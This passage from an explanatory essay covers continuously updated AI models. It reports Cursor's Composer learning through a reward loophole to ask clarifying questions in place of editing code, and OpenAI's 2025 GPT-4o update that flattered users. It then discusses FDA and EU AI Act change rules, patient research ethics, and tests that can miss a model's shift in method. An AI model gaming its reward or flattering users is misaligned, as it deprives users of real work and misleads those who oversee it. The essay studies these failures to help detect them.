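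Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples, but they don't explain how they noticed it. In the invented numbers, a penalty of 1 makes a broken call worse than a proper attempt, while a penalty of 0.5 would not have been enough for these requests.

### Questions instead of edits

The second problem was in the part of the reward based on the model's edits. A bad edit could lower the reward but not writing code couldn't, so Composer learned to respond to risky requests with a clarifying question.

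If a good edit earns +1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, asking has the higher expected reward whenever the edit has less than an even chance of being good. This is sometimes desirable, since Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Under this simple scheme, the model would still edit whenever it was likely to succeed. But the real reward function had a quirk, which Cursor doesn't explain in detail, and because of it the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply.

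This time, Jackson and colleagues say that monitoring caught the change. They chart the share of edits over time and report that they modified the reward function to stabilise that share, but they don't give the new formula.

They argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live training but also harder to get away with, because a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users who need working code will object. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but in both of their examples it did not. A user may well have been annoyed by a broken tool call, but that could not affect training because the rule had deleted the example. The loopholes were in the rules for collecting and scoring data, rather than in weak tests as in the logged reward hacking experiments. Such rules are easy to overlook because they look like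 routine data handling.

Simulated training had also produced odd behaviors. The Cursor Research Team saw Composer 2 begin to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the command line instead of its other tools. The engineers watch for such behaviors and occasionally add a reward to counter one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback had already changed a more widely used model in an unintended way. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version of the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to please users "sycophancy".

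OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a discrete update that made a model more sycophantic. OpenAI trained a new version, tested it and decided to release it, and the model did not go on learning from its conversations afterwards. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good separately, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

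A small change in weighting can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal gives the honest answer 1.0 and the flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.90 to 0.74. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.75. The order reverses at about 43%, even if neither signal changes.

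Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, and in A/B tests the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

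The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had trained the model to improve. The test was therefore likely to favor flattery, as the training had. A held-out test set can have a similar problem when it shares the training data's misleading cues. The company only partly acknowledged this weakness in its account.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, the company changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when metrics look good. If OpenAI had been releasing models on Cursor's schedule, about 14 versions could have gone out between that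 Friday and Monday, each trained on reactions to the one before.

### Approving changes in advance

No regulator had to approve these updates. But makers of medical software in the United States usually need permission for a significant change to an authorized device, and retraining a model can count as one. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without applying again.

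The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 version with the same title. It recommends three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version
- an assessment of the risks and benefits, both of each change and of all of them together.

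In the 2024 version, the FDA also asks whether staff or software will make the changes, how often the changes will happen, and whether every copy of the device will change the same way.

The FDA's webinar on the guidance, *Final Guidance* (2025), describes a hypothetical system that highlights possible cancers during imaging. Its plan lets the maker retrain the model to work faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. The maker can release a version that is 20% faster and equally accurate to hospitals without a new application. It would need one for a version that uses a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

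Few makers of AI devices use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues found them for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025.

The guidance explicitly covers devices whose software updates the model automatically, and suggests that makers set firm limits on such updates. It is less clear whether any authorized device works this way. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) in Medical Devices* (2020), the FDA stated that it had cleared or approved only locked algorithms. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices on the market were still locked. By June 2026 the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 AI devices. *AEGIS* (2026), a proposal for monitoring medical AI, describes those in use as "generally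 locked", which allows for exceptions, but none of these sources names one.

Other countries are no more permissive. China does not allow a device to keep learning while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026). *A decade of review in global regulation and research* (2025) finds that Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked versions.

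### Feedback loops and the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and software for uses such as hiring. CERRE, a European research centre, sets out the rules in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A change counts as a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that keep learning after release if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them.

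Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the data the systems later learn from. Providers must also have measures to deal with any of these feedback loops that remain.

A loop can arise even when every record is accurate. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients with a certain warning sign would deteriorate without early treatment. A model alerts doctors to all 100, and treatment prevents 30 of the 40 cases. Only 10 patients deteriorate, so a model retrained on the new records estimates the risk at 10%, although that figure is low because the alerts led to treatment. If the threshold for an alert is 20%, the alerts stop and 40 patients deteriorate in the next group. Developers could reduce this problem by including the treatment in the data, but they would still need a way to estimate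 what happens to patients without it.

These obligations were due to apply in August 2026, but an EU regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed them to late 2027 or 2028, depending on the system (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Even then, they would not normally cover a product like Composer or ChatGPT, because ordinary coding help and general conversation are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

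It's also unclear how precisely a provider must describe future changes. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specify a level of detail. CERRE gives the example of a company that regularly retrains its hiring software on the latest 12 months of applications. The type of data stays the same, but the software's relative accuracy across demographic groups may change. Whether this is routine maintenance or a substantial modification may depend on how broadly the vendor wrote the original assessment, which gives vendors a reason to write it broadly.

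### Are the patients research subjects?

Regulators mostly ask whether a changing device stays safe. But Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?* that when a device learns from patients to improve the care of others, those patients are research subjects and hospitals should treat them as such.

Sparrow and colleagues start from the Belmont Report, an influential American statement of research ethics from the 1970s, which distinguishes medical practice, aimed solely at the individual patient's wellbeing, from research, aimed at knowledge that applies more generally. They note that a patient would usually get the same benefit from a locked copy of the device, so the learning must serve future patients instead. The learning is also essentially the same process as the model's original training,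 which other ethicists already classify as research.

They add that continuous learning gives the manufacturer an interest in the patient's data. The manufacturer might encourage doctors to use the device on someone with a rare condition because the case would be valuable for training, even if the device isn't the best choice for that person.

The main exception is a device that learns from one patient for that patient's benefit alone, such as an implant that adjusts its seizure predictions to its wearer. If the manufacturer also used the results to improve other people's implants, the exception would no longer apply.

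If the argument is right, an ethics board would have to review the use of such a device, and patients might have to give consent. Sparrow and colleagues consider several objections:

- **The learning is harmless because the regulator has approved its limits.** They reply that the limits exist because there is a risk. A model can learn a dangerous association, and even an improvement can cause errors if doctors still trust the device as much or as little as they did before.
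- **Modern hospitals learn from all their patients, so oversight should depend on the risk and not on the label "research".** They answer that the manufacturer's relationship with the patient differs from the doctor's, whatever the risk, and that some defenders of learning hospitals also want research-style protections when patients bear extra burdens.
- **It is quality improvement, which hospitals can often do without a research review.** They find this more plausible when a model learns from one hospital's patients to improve care there, but they still think the risks are too great for a general exemption.
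- **It resembles surgical innovation, which often escapes the rules for research.** A surgeon tries a new technique in the hope of helping the patient on the table, they respond, whereas the patient whose data train a model usually gains nothing over the locked version.

The argument is strongest for a manufacturer that pools data from many hospitals and sells the improved model. It is weaker for a single hospital, where today's patients may return next year and benefit from the update. It also applies beyond adaptive devices, because a company that retrains a locked model on patients' records once a year uses those records for the same purpose, only more slowly. Sparrow and colleagues would probably accept this, since they regard the original training as research too, but it means that the speed of the updates isn't what matters morally.

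The FDA has not settled whether the learning itself is research. At its webinar, a member of an ethics board asked whether tests on people under an approved plan would need the agency's permission as clinical investigations. Aneesh Deoras of the FDA answered that it would depend on the device and the data. He expected most such studies to pose no significant risk, though the maker might still have to work with a hospital's ethics board. His answer applied only to tests of a new version.

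One solution Sparrow and colleagues discuss is to let a limited number of devices learn, treat that as research with the usual protections, and then give everyone else the resulting model. Most patients would use a locked device.

Pooling data across hospitals creates another problem, which Hatherley and Sparrow examined in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2022). When each hospital's copy of a model learns separately, the copies diverge, and a patient may get a different answer in another city. Training every copy on shared data keeps them the same, but the common model may fit some groups worse than a local one would. Some patients would then contribute data to an update that makes the device less accurate for people like them.

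### Would a test at each update reveal a new method?

The approved plan for Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, shows what regulators currently check. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated model had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The developers tested it on patients outside the training data and checked that it did no worse than the old version in various subgroups.

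The scanner example shows what such a check can miss. Suppose an update switches a chest X-ray model from the lesion rule to the scanner rule, and the lesion rule's errors are spread evenly across all groups.

| Test patients | Lesion rule: sensitivity, specificity | Scanner rule: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 90%, 90% | 90%, 90% |
| Portable scanner | 90%, 90% | 100%, 0% |
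| Fixed scanner | 90%, 90% | 0%, 100% |

The overall figures are the same under both rules. Figures for subgroups by age or sex would be the same too, unless age or sex were related to the scanner. Splitting the patients by scanner shows the change in sensitivity and specificity, but accuracy is still 90% in both groups under either rule. The developers therefore have to choose both the right subgroup and the right measure, which they are unlikely to do unless they already suspect the scanner.

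Under China's rules, retraining a model on new data counts as a major change if it makes a statistically significant difference to performance. Otherwise the change is minor, and the maker can handle it internally. An update that replaced the lesion rule with the scanner rule but left the overall score at 90% could pass as minor.

Developers could also compare the old and new versions case by case. In the example with 1,000 X-rays, the two rules disagree on 18% of the images, even though their scores are equal. But the image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained from different random seeds disagreed on 16% of the standard test without any deliberate change. A high rate of disagreement is therefore a reason to investigate an update, but developers can learn little from it about what has changed.

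Frequent updates can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose a company rejects any version whose rate of editing is more than 1% below the previous version's, and each update lowers the rate by 0.5%. Every version passes, but after 24 updates the rate has fallen by 11%. Also comparing each version with a fixed reference from months earlier would reveal the decline.

An update to one system can also cause harm through another. CERRE describes a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses those ratings to set alarms on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives ratings that mean something slightly different from those its maker tested it on, so its alarms may become less reliable. A performance test of the first system would show only the improvement.

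In the two best-documented cases, the useful warnings came from observing the model's behavior rather than from a performance score. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits, and OpenAI's testers felt that GPT-4o's manner was off. Tracking simple behaviors, such as how often a model's output includes edits, questions or agreement, takes little effort and doesn't require knowing why they changed.

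A more specific test is to alter a suspected cue and count how many answers change, as Adebayo and colleagues did with hospital tags. Once engineers have prepared the altered images, they can run the test automatically on every new version, and a change control plan could require each version to pass before release. The test can reveal a change of method even when the score stays at 90%. But it covers only the cues on the engineers' list, and a model that learns from live data may start using a cue that didn't exist when they wrote the list, such as the label that a newly installed scanner prints on its images.
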